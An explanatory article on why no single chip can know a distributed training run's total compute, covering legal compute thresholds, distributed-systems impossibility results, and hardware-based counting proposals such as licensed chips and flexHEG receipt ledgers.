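# Why no single chip can know the total compute of a distributed training run

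## What a training run's total compute is and which rules depend on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers use the figure to plan and compare their models. Since 2023, lawmakers have written several laws and bills that apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. The most common threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

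Lawmakers chose this measure because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), the policy researcher Lennart Heim argues for using the threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, but not as the sole basis for deciding which rules a model should face.

Training the largest models takes thousands of processors running for weeks or months, and each processor performs only a small part of the computation. A compute threshold therefore applies to a total that no single processor produces. Anyone who wants hardware to help check compliance must determine whether the processors could establish that total themselves or whether someone else must track it.

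### Chips, clusters and training steps

A language model is mainly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training starts with useless weights and improves them through a great many small corrections.

Each correction follows the same routine. The model receives a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. The computer measures how wrong the predictions were, then calculates the gradient, which is how much and in which direction a small change to each weight would change the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. One pass through this routine is a training step. A training run is the whole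 computation, across all its steps and stages, that produces one trained model.

The arithmetic takes place on chips. Here, "chip" means an AI accelerator, a processor for this kind of calculation with its own memory, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU. A host, an ordinary computer in the same machine, gives the chip its program, data and settings. A cluster is a set of chips that share a fast network and a common management system. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the Meta Llama Team's paper on a family of language models, describes a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. Each server has eight GPUs and two ordinary processors, and each rack holds two servers. Meta used up to about 16,000 of the GPUs to train its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B.

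The chips in a run divide the work of every training step. They can split up the batch of text, the model, or both, as large runs do. They exchange results over the network during the step and again at its end, so that the update to the weights reflects the whole batch rather than one chip's share.

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Engineers often write FLOP, short for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip performs per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, rather than to its speed. The thresholds in this section all refer to total operations, not to rates. A manufacturer can print a chip's speed on a data sheet,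 but the total depends on how long the chip ran and how close it came to that speed. A slow chip that runs for months may perform more operations than a fast one that runs for a day.

### Two ways to count the total

Heim mentions the two usual ways to find a training run's total compute, which are to calculate it from the model's specifications or to infer it from records of hardware use.

The calculation from the model's specifications uses a rule of thumb:

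total operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 comes from the routine above. To make a prediction, the computer uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out the gradient takes about twice as many, which adds four. Developers use the rule widely, although it ignores some smaller items, including the part of the calculation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The rule applies directly to dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token.

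The count from hardware use multiplies four quantities:

total operations = number of chips × time × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips achieve on the training work. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published the figures, though the model dates from 2024 and is no longer near the frontier. Heim notes that developers now publish such figures less often than they used to, probably for competitive reasons. The model is dense, with 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same total that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports for this stage of training.

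The hardware figures are consistent with this. In the main configuration, 16,384 chips each sustained about 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) operations a second, at 41% utilisation. Together they performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, the whole computation takes around 67 days without interruption. Each step in this configuration processed about 16 million tokens, which required roughly 4 × 10^19 operations and took about six seconds.

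Divided evenly among 16,384 chips, the total is about 2.3 × 10^21 operations per chip. The real shares would have differed somewhat because the configuration changed during the run. Meta also lists a set-up with 8,192 chips, each sustaining 430 trillion operations a second, and one for very long texts in which 16,384 chips each sustained 380 trillion. In its log of interruptions, Meta attributes 148 to faulty GPUs alone. Calculating the total from the hardware means counting the operations in each configuration separately and leaving out the time when the chips were idle.

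A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years, to reach a legal threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip ten times as fast would still need about 790 years. In practice, no chip will ever cross the threshold by itself, so a limit of 10^26 on each chip's own counter would never take effect.

### Why both counts need facts about the whole run

The rule of thumb requires the number of weights in the complete model and the total number of tokens that all the chips processed. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, and the calculation should count only those active weights. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to a list of published models. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active for any one token,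 and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The paper's estimate is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion weights would have given about 4 × 10^25, which is some thirty times too high and, unlike the correct estimate, above the European threshold.

The hardware count avoids questions about the model's design, but it needs the number of chips and the working time of each, which can't be learned from one chip alone. The smallest total on the *UberWeb* list is 1.8 × 10^22 operations, for a model with 3 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens. Eight chips could complete that run with about 2.3 × 10^21 operations each. This matches the average per chip in the Llama run and, at the same speed, would also take about 67 days. A counter of one chip's operations would therefore give the same reading in both runs, although the Llama total is about two thousand times as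 large.

The two methods can also give slightly different totals because they may not count the same operations. Utilisation, as Meta defines it, includes only the operations the model's mathematics requires. Some training programs discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and a counter inside the chip would also include this repeated work. Meta avoided this repetition when it trained on texts of ordinary length, so the difference should be small for most of its run.

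A larger uncertainty is which computations belong in the total. In a 2025 essay, the research organisation Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind describe the standard approach as a sum over two stages: pre-training, where the model learns from a large body of text, and post-training, which refines it. They point out that this sum often leaves out other computation, such as training a small model to imitate a larger one, training a separate model to grade the first model's answers, or having an existing model write some of the training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote such text, using about a quarter as much computation as phi-4's pre-training.

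According to the same essay, the EU's AI Act includes the generation of synthetic text in the total, while the American executive order of 2023 did not. The same operation may therefore count under one rule and not the other, although the chip does the same arithmetic either way. Whether it counts depends on how someone uses the text, which may happen months later and on other chips.

### The thresholds in law

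According to Pistillo and colleagues, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 was the first government measure to contain a compute threshold. It required companies to notify the US government about "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, and to share safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, so the threshold no longer has legal force, but later laws reused much of its wording.

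California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. He signed its successor, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and has many possible uses. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release one and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

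New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different test, which combined the 10^26 figure with a condition that the computation had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the cost condition and defines a frontier model almost word for word as California does. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

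In December 2026 the New York threshold is therefore law but not yet in effect. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois has a comparable law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

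The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted on 13 June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act treats such models as carrying systemic risk and places additional obligations on their providers. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission may change the threshold as technology develops. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

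The United States has had no federal compute threshold in force since the executive order was revoked. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote on 2 December that the states were acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would again cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill as introduced would also stop the states from adding certain obligations, though one of its sponsors has since proposed to let stricter state laws stand. The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws by other means, but none of those attempts has been a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase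 State AI*, 2026).

### What the legal wording refers to

In each of these texts, the number of operations is a property of a model. The executive order referred to "any model", the two state laws refer to "a foundation model", and the European text refers to the computation used for "its training", where "its" means the general-purpose model. None of the definitions mentions a chip, a number of chips or a place, so the total is defined the same way whether a developer trains the model on one cluster or five. The state laws also count later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer, so the total may grow after the original run ends.

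The duties fall on people and companies. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. A company that plans to use that much can come under the law in the first week of a run, when its chips have performed only a small fraction of 10^26 operations, and even a perfect count of those operations would not show that the law applies.

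In addition to its training threshold, Executive Order 14110 had one rule about equipment, which required reports on computing clusters above a certain performance. Heim treats this as a separate type of threshold because it has no direct connection with training. An operator can work out a cluster's speed from the number of chips and their data sheets before any training begins, whereas applying a training threshold requires a record of the computation performed.

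For now, developers work out that history themselves. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum, along with their revenue and their connections to New York. A developer that runs its training openly has the facts it needs, since it chose the model, the data and the number of chips.

People disagree about whether the hardware could ever take over counting the total. Some think that a party outside the chips who can see the whole run, such as the developer or cluster operator, has to keep the count. Others think that suitably built chips could record their own shares, pass the records along with their results, and add up the total between them.

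## The view that the total must be counted outside the chip

People who think the total must be counted outside the chips argue that a chip can calculate only with the information it receives. If a chip could receive the same information in a small run and a large one, it cannot calculate the right total for both, however fast it is. This argument comes from the theory of distributed systems, the branch of computer science that studies how separate processors work together by sending messages. It holds only under certain conditions, and real training clusters meet some of them better than others.

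### What a chip can observe

A chip's local view is everything it can observe: its host's instructions, the contents of its memory, its counter readings, and the messages it sends and receives. During training, the memory holds some or all of the model's weights, and the messages bring gradients and other intermediate results from other chips. A counter can record multiplications, energy use or clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's work). Modern GPUs already track many such quantities, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report that grew out of a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers.

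The local view doesn't include the counters and memories of other chips, the developer's plans, or anything that happens after the chip has finished its part.

For example, chip A performs 100 operations, receives the number 7 from chip B, and stops. In one run, chip B gets the 7 by adding 3 and 4, which takes one operation. In another, it gets the 7 by adding up a list of 1,001 numbers, which takes 1,000 operations. The total is 101 operations in the first run and 1,100 in the second, but chip A's local view is identical in both because it follows the same instructions on the same data and receives the same message.

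Any calculation chip A makes depends only on its local view. Because that view is the same in both runs, the result is the same too. But the true totals differ, so the result is wrong for at least one of the runs, however long or sophisticated the calculation is.

The argument requires chip A's two views to match exactly. If chip B had sent "7, which took 1,000 operations", the views would have differed, and chip A could have added the figure to its own count. Messages in ordinary training do not include such figures, but people who think chips could keep the total propose adding them as signed receipts.

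### Knowledge in distributed systems

Computer scientists worked out this kind of reasoning in the 1980s. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines precisely what it means for a processor to know something. A processor knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation in which the processor would have the same view. "Know" here doesn't imply that the processor understands anything. In the example, chip A does not know that the total is 101, because its view would be the same in another possible run where the total is 1,100.

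Chandy and Misra use a similar definition in *How Processes Learn* (1985, with a longer journal version in 1986). They call two computations isomorphic with respect to a process if that process does exactly the same thing in both. From this they prove that if a process does not know a fact about other processes and later does, a chain of messages must have run from them to it in the meantime, directly or through intermediaries. Internal work alone never adds to what a process knows about the others.

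The reading on another chip's counter is a fact of this kind, so a chip can obtain it only through a chain of messages sent after the other chip did the work. Such chains exist throughout a training run, because the chips combine their results at every step, but the theorem shows only that a chain is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Chip A received a message from chip B and still could not work out how much work chip B had done. Gradients, like the 7, are results, and training software sends them without a record of the work that produced them.

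Chandy and Misra also show that a process cannot track a changing fact about other processes exactly at all times, because it must be unsure of the fact during the change. Any running total is therefore slightly out of date. Moving the count to a central server does not remove this limit, since the server also depends on messages from the chips, but a delay of a few seconds hardly matters in a run that lasts for months. The main advantage of an outside party such as the developer is that it chose the chips for the run, so it knows which ones to count.

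In Halpern and Moses's terms, a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know the fact, even if no member does. The chips' total operation count fits this definition because each chip can hold its own count but none holds the total. On the view that the total must be counted outside the chip, a developer or inspector fills the role of that "someone" by combining the counts.

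Halpern and Moses's framework doesn't rule out a member of the group taking this role. They mention programs that detect deadlock, a state in which processors are all waiting for each other. At first only the group as a whole has the information, and the detection program brings it together in one place. This works only if the processors pass on the relevant information.

### Why identical processors cannot count themselves

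The best-known results on counting concern identical processors. The usual model is a ring, in which each processor exchanges messages with one neighbour on its left and one on its right. All processors run the same program from the same starting state, and none has a serial number. They are deterministic, so the same state and incoming messages always lead to the same next state. In each round, every processor sends its messages, receives those of its neighbours, and moves to a new state. Each processor should eventually stop and output the number of processors in the ring.

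No program can do this for rings of every size. The proof compares a small ring of n processors with a large ring of 2n:

1. Before the first round, every processor in both rings is in the same starting state.
2. Because they are in the same state and run the same program, all the processors send the same message to the left and the same message to the right. Each of them therefore also receives the same two messages.
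3. From the same state and with the same incoming messages, all the processors in both rings move to the same new state.
4. Steps 2 and 3 apply again in the next round, and in every round after that. However many rounds pass, all the processors in both rings remain in step.
5. Suppose the program works on the small ring, so that after some number of rounds every processor stops and gives the answer n. The processors in the large ring are in the same state at that moment, so they also stop and answer n. The correct answer there is 2n.

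Attiya, Snir and Warmuth, in *Computing on an Anonymous Ring* (1988), prove a version about sums, which is closer to the problem of training compute. Every processor starts with the number 1 and has to find the sum of all the numbers in the ring. No algorithm can do this correctly on two rings of different sizes.

The same reasoning applies if each processor starts with a count of the operations it has performed, such as 5 × 10^21. A ring of 16,384 processors has then performed a total of about 8.2 × 10^25 operations, and a ring of 32,768 about 1.6 × 10^26. The processors go through identical states in both rings, although only the second total exceeds the American threshold of 10^26.

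Attiya and colleagues show that giving the processors different starting data, as the chips in a training run have, does not remove the difficulty when the ring can be of any size. They build a long ring that repeats the data of a shorter one many times. Information can travel only one place around the ring per round, so a processor in the middle of the repeats receives the same information as its counterpart in the short ring until that counterpart stops. It therefore stops at the same time with the same answer, whatever data lies further along. Their theorem covers every yes-or-no question whose answer depends on the data. One example is whether the ring contains more than a certain number of 1s, which has the same form as a compute threshold.

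Random numbers help only partly. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh give each processor its own source of random numbers, so that identical processors soon begin to behave differently. The processors can then find the exact size of the ring if they are given a number N such that the true size is at least N and less than 2N. Without such a number, no algorithm that is certain to stop can keep its probability of error within a fixed bound.

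Itai and Rodeh offer a weaker alternative, in which the messages eventually stop and the processors very probably hold the right number. The processors cannot tell that the calculation has finished, but an outside observer could by examining all the links. Fokkink and Samsom make wrong answers less likely in *Variations of the Itai-Rodeh Algorithm for Computing Anonymous Ring Size*, but note that some possibility of error is inevitable.

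Many of these results build on work by Dana Angluin, who showed in 1980 that identical processors cannot always choose a leader. Itai and Rodeh summarise her argument with a ring of four, in which processors on opposite sides are always in the same state. If one enters the state that marks it as leader, the one opposite enters it at the same moment.

### How real chips differ from the ring

Chips in a data centre have serial numbers, and some contain a secret key for signing messages, so they are not anonymous. Attiya and colleagues explain that if every processor in a ring has its own label, the processors can count themselves. The one with the highest label can act as leader and send a message around the ring, and each processor adds its own data before passing it on. When the message returns, the leader has a description of the whole ring, which it can send around again for the others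 to read.

The ring proof shows that chips can't count themselves unless they have labels to tell them apart or know the size of the network in advance. It does not show that a real cluster is unable to count its chips. The labels must also appear in the messages, because, as Fokkink and Samsom observe, a processor that cannot reveal its identity to the others is in much the same position as one without an identity. A training program can run without passing serial numbers between chips, and then those numbers do not help with the count.

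Even in a network with a leader, counting the processors takes time. *Computing in Anonymous Dynamic Networks Is Linear* (2022) studies networks that have one leader and connections that can change from round to round. Counting is possible in these networks, but for about 2n rounds, the leader's history can be identical in a network of n processors and one of n + 1. An answer given before then would be wrong for one of the two networks.

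According to *Polynomial Anonymous Dynamic Distributed Computing without a Unique Leader* (2021), deterministic counting is impossible in such networks if the processors do not know how many leaders there are. The proof again uses two networks, one twice as large as the other. A training run on several clusters, each with its own coordinating computer, is loosely similar. Unlike the anonymous processors in the paper, those computers have names and addresses, but each would still have to learn how many others were involved.

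A real chip could get the total more simply. The software that starts a training job usually gives each process a rank (its place in the group) and the size of the group, because the processes need both to divide the data and combine their results. A chip in a job with 16,384 chips may therefore have that figure in its memory. If all the chips do the same amount of work, it could reasonably estimate the total by multiplying its own count by 16,384. The host could also send it the finished total.

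### Being told a total and being able to check it

The claim that no chip can know the total is imprecise. A chip may receive a figure for the total, but it cannot check that figure from its own measurements.

Under Halpern and Moses' definition, whether a chip knows the group size depends on which runs are possible. If the host always supplies the correct size, a chip that receives the figure 16,384 knows the size in the full technical sense. If the host could also supply a wrong figure while everything else in the chip's view stayed the same, the chip does not know it. The chip's contents are the same in both cases. Only the host's reliability differs, and the chip cannot observe that.

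A group-size setting can be correct and still lead someone to undercount the compute used to train a model. The chips in a job use the setting to divide their work, and it normally describes only that job. A developer may train one model with several jobs, perhaps on different clusters. Anyone who calculated the model's total from one job's setting would miss the other jobs, and this error would not disrupt the training.

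Valid signatures from 16,384 different devices give a chip good evidence that at least that many devices are present. They give it no evidence that there are no others, because the chip can't detect a device whose messages never reach it.

A lower bound on a run's compute can be enough to show that the run crossed a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a developer who wants to show that a run stayed below the threshold needs an upper bound. A chip could supply one only if every result it received came with a trustworthy record of the computation used to produce it.

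### What a fixed limit on each chip would do

Giving each chip its own limit would still require knowing how many chips the run uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that argues for the ability to halt very large training runs, discusses chips that would shut down after a set number of operations. If the limit is L and the run uses N chips, the run can reach N × L operations before any chip stops. To keep the total below 10^26, L has to be lower than 10^26 divided by N, but the chip cannot check N.

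The right limit varies greatly with the size of the run. The table shows each chip's share of a run of 10^26 operations, assuming the work is divided evenly and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the rate in Meta's Llama run.

| Chips in the run | Operations per chip | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 6.1 × 10^21 | 177 days |
| 100,000 | 10^21 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10^20 | 3 days |

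A per-chip limit of 6.1 × 10^21 operations would catch the run on 16,384 chips just as it reached the threshold. A developer with 100,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, six times the threshold, before any chip reached that limit.

A limit of 10^21 operations per chip would catch the run on 100,000 chips, but it would also stop any chip that had spent 29 days on small, unrelated jobs. Eight chips working together would reach it after about 8 × 10^21 operations in total, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B stayed below the American threshold but took about 2.3 × 10^21 operations per chip, so this limit would have stopped Meta's chips less than halfway through.

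Faster chips would shorten the times in the table without changing the number of operations per chip. A limit that resets periodically would not help much, because a chip busy with small jobs all month performs as many operations in that month as one that takes part in a large run.

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that limits on individual chips do not cap the size of a run. They worry that someone might deliberately split a large run into pieces that each stay below the limit, and they conclude that the authorities would have to link records of use across devices, clusters and time. The problem also arises without deliberate evasion, because every large training run divides its work among many chips.

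O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible arrangement in which a chip needs a digital licence to work. Each licence covers a set amount of computation on one particular chip, and the provider signs it so the chip can recognise a forgery. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another licence. If each licence covered 10^21 operations, a chip running continuously at the Llama rate for three years would use about 38 of them.

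Under this system, the provider can add up the operations it has authorised. For example, 100,000 such licences authorise 10^26 operations. The provider can also record which chips received them. However, this record is kept outside the chips and covers everything they do, so the provider would need to ask the operator what the licences were for to tell one very large run from thousands of small jobs.

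### What hosts and network equipment can see

If a chip can measure too little of a training run, the equipment around it might be able to measure more. The nearest candidates are the host, the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, and the switches that pass messages between servers.

O'Gara and colleagues consider hosts, network cards and switches when they discuss how to verify which chips make up a cluster. A host can detect the connections inside its own server and the server's links to the network, but it may lack information about the layout of the whole cluster. Each server in Meta's cluster had eight GPUs, so a host was directly connected to eight of the 16,384 chips in the run. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A switch may carry traffic for many more chips than a host does, but its information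 is still limited to its neighbours, as a chip's is.

The same report describes chips that would check each other's cryptographic identities and exchange data with only a limited number of partners. This limit could make a large cluster harder to assemble, but it wouldn't by itself reveal the cluster's size. In a ring, for example, every chip has two partners, whether there are eight chips or 16,384.

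Cluster management software collects information from many devices, so it can show more than a single chip can. O'Gara and colleagues point out that operators can already use it to see in detail how a cluster's equipment is configured, and they think it may be the easiest solution for a cooperative operator. They are less sure that governments could require such software and rely on it, since an operator might be able to tamper with it cheaply, and data centres combine equipment and management tools from different suppliers. Tampering matters less when training is run openly, and the software can then supply much of the information needed for a count, though that information goes to the cluster's operators.

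### Who could hold the sum

The developer is in the best position to keep the total because it planned the run and can add up work from different clusters and stages. But the law regulates the developer, so a regulator that wants to verify the developer's total needs another source.

A compute provider, which owns chips and rents them out, can supply part of the evidence. It records how many chips each customer used and for how long, but not necessarily which model the work was for. When a developer rents from several providers, each provider has records of only part of the total.

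An inspector, such as a regulator or independent auditor, could request records from all of these companies and compare them. The inspector could also examine material from the training, such as saved copies of the weights.

Chips could still help an outside inspector count the total. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter in the chip measures its activity, and the chip signs the reading with a secret key. The inspector uses a matching public key to confirm which chip the reading came from, then adds up the readings. The signature protects each reading against alteration, but the inspector still has to know which chips took part. As O'Gara and colleagues say, a complete measurement depends on knowing how the cluster was configured and which devices it included.

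Counting compute outside the chip reduces privacy. A single total reveals fairly little, but an inspector checking it needs the records behind it, such as the number of chips, their working hours and perhaps the size of the model. O'Gara and colleagues warn that sharing data with a government agency or other third party creates another place it could leak from. They add that fear of leaks might push developers to work faster to stay ahead of competitors who could learn from their methods. For military projects, the mere existence of a reporting system could be a security risk.

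O'Gara and colleagues also worry about the power such records would give whoever holds them. A government could use them to watch or control legitimate activity, and a central collection would attract attackers. They recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages. Objections over privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. To reduce the intrusion, they suggest monitoring only the highest-risk hardware, such as large systems of high-performance AI chips, and exempting other equipment such as gaming GPUs. That would spare most computer owners, but the companies that train the largest models would still have to open their records to someone.

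## The view that chips could add up the total between them

Some researchers want the hardware to count a training run's compute, partly because outside inspection reduces privacy. They propose fitting every AI chip with a second, trusted processor that records the chip's work and exchanges records with the processors on other chips. The chips in a run would then add up the total together, and a regulator might not need to see the developer's records.

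An early version of this view appeared in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The paper presented export controls as the most promising near-term use of the mechanisms it proposed, but also suggested that developers could use them to report credibly on training runs above the threshold in the 2023 executive order. Each data-centre chip would contain a security module that checked for up-to-date firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. If the check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. The user would still have to report the amount of computation, but someone else could verify the report.

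Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the CNAS report, later developed a more ambitious design with James Petrie, Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) outlined the design, and a three-part report commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency followed in 2025. The design is meant for agreements between rival states that might not accept any outside inspector, but its method of counting operations would work the same way under a domestic law.

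### A second processor beside each chip

In the flexHEG design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small general-purpose computer called the secure processor (the guarantee processor in the 2025 report). Data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the secure processor or through a buffer it can read. This arrangement, which the designers call an interlock, lets the processor measure traffic and block it.

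The technical part of the 2025 report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), recommends starting with the network card. Results bound for another server already pass through this card, and another manufacturer's card can replace it. One such card might serve a whole server. A cluster like Meta's, with 16,384 GPUs at eight per server, would then need 2,048 secure processors.

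The processor also needs to know how much work its own chip has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this from the chip's performance counters, the programs it executes, or its power consumption. The secure processor could check that the chip really performed the calculations by repeating a small random sample and comparing the results.

If it could not rely on the chip's counters at all, it could still time the work with its own clock. Multiplying the working time by the chip's peak rate gives an upper bound on the number of operations. At the 41% utilisation of Meta's Llama run, though, that bound would be about 2.4 times the actual number.

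### Signed statements and authenticated links

A record from another chip is useful only if the receiving processor can verify where it came from. Attestation makes this possible by having a device sign a statement about its state or activity with its secret key, as in the metering scheme of O'Gara and colleagues. The statement can identify the device's firmware, so the receiver can confirm that the sender counts by the same rules.

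CNAS notes that companies already use related techniques widely. Google, for example, checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

Signing every message in this way would take too much computation, so Petrie and Aarne use the devices' permanent keys mainly to set up faster links:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each secure processor looks up the public keys of its partners, either in a table stored on the device or by asking an outside authority for approval.
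3. It creates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends this key to its partners in a form that only they can decrypt.
4. From then on, it encrypts its data with the session key and adds a code that reveals any alteration.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that protecting all the traffic on the fast links between GPUs would take about 3% of an Nvidia H100's computing power. Some network switches add up data from several chips to reduce traffic. These switches would need secure processors too, because they must decrypt the data before adding it.

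The choice in step 2 affects privacy. With a table on the device, the chips can form a cluster without notifying anyone, whereas an outside authority would learn the cluster's layout before the run began.

### Receipts that lead back to the random starting weights

Chips pass their counts to each other in receipts. A receipt is a signed record of the computation that produced a result, and it is sent with that result. In a training step, chips send each other activations (the intermediate outputs of the model's layers) and gradients, and then update the weights. Each of these results would have a receipt. When a chip uses a result, its secure processor merges the receipt into its own record, and the chip sends the enlarged record with its next result. The receipt for the finished weights therefore covers all the earlier results, back to the start of the run.

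A new model's weights start as random numbers, and a processor that had to tell them apart from trained weights might get it wrong. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues suggests that the secure processor could avoid this problem by writing the random weights into memory itself. Petrie and Aarne also propose that the operator switch every chip off and on again before the run to clear any results left over from earlier work.

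Secure processors could shorten a receipt before anyone outside sees it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview in the three-part report, gives the example of a receipt listing the operations that devices A, B and C contributed to a result. The processors could reduce this list to its sum, and the sum to a statement that the result took fewer than a certain number of operations. A developer could give the regulator only that statement.

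### Why chips can't just add the totals they receive

Chips in a training run exchange results in both directions, step after step, which makes the receipts harder to add up than it may seem. Suppose two chips each do one unit of work per step, then send each other their running totals. Each chip adds the total it receives to its own.

After the first step, both chips have 1 + 1 = 2, which is correct. In the second step, each does another unit of work, which brings its total to 3. It then adds the 3 it receives from the other chip and gets 6, although the two chips have done only four units of work between them. After the third step, they have 7 + 7 = 14 instead of 6. The error arises because each chip's total already includes the other's earlier work, which the other then counts again.

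After ten steps, the chips' total would be 2,046 instead of 20. The error grows faster with more chips. If all 16,384 chips in Meta's run had exchanged totals in this way at every six-second step, their total would have passed 10^26 operations in the third step, about 18 seconds into the run.

Petrie and Aarne give an example of double-counting. One chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends back its own result with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds its own 2,000 to that total, it gets 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. The 2024 report listed double-counting as a question for further research, and Petrie and Aarne propose a solution in their report.

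### A ledger with one entry per chip

The solution is to keep each chip's contribution separate. Every secure processor holds a ledger of the number of operations each chip has performed. As its own chip works, the processor raises only that chip's entry. It sends the whole ledger ahead of every result. When a ledger arrives from another chip, the processor keeps the larger of the two numbers for each entry. The total is the sum of the entries.

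For the two chips that each do one unit of work per step, the methods compare as follows:

| Step | True total | Total if chips add what they receive | Ledger after the exchange | Sum of the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | A: 1, B: 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | A: 2, B: 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | A: 3, B: 3 | 6 |

Keeping the larger number works because a chip's count never goes down. If one ledger has 500 for a chip and another has 700, the 700 is more recent and already includes the 500. The result is therefore the same even if a message arrives late, arrives twice or takes several routes.

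Programmers have long used the same method for other purposes. Distributed software uses vector clocks, with one counter per process, to work out which events could have influenced which others. Some databases use grow-only counters to add up counts, such as page views, across several servers. Each server raises only its own entry, and the servers merge their lists by keeping the larger value for each entry.

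The ledger needs a different label for each chip, so each secure processor creates a new random one when its chip starts up. The processors in the ring proof had no such labels, so the proof doesn't rule out this method. If a chip fails and restarts, it gets a new label and a new entry, but its old entry still counts toward the total.

For every other chip, a chip's ledger shows the highest count that could have influenced the data the ledger's chip now holds, which may not be the latest count. This is close to the right quantity for a model's total compute, because work whose results never reached the model did not help to produce it. Petrie and Aarne mention a possible exception, which is work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate training text.

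#### How much data the ledger adds

If all the chips list their entries in the same fixed order and use 8 bytes for each, a ledger for 16,384 chips takes up about 131 kilobytes. At the Llama rate, an 8-byte count of single operations would run out after about 13 hours, so the entries would have to count in larger units, such as millions of operations. Petrie and Aarne use 16 bytes for each chip's identifier and 12 for its count, and they estimate that a ledger for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

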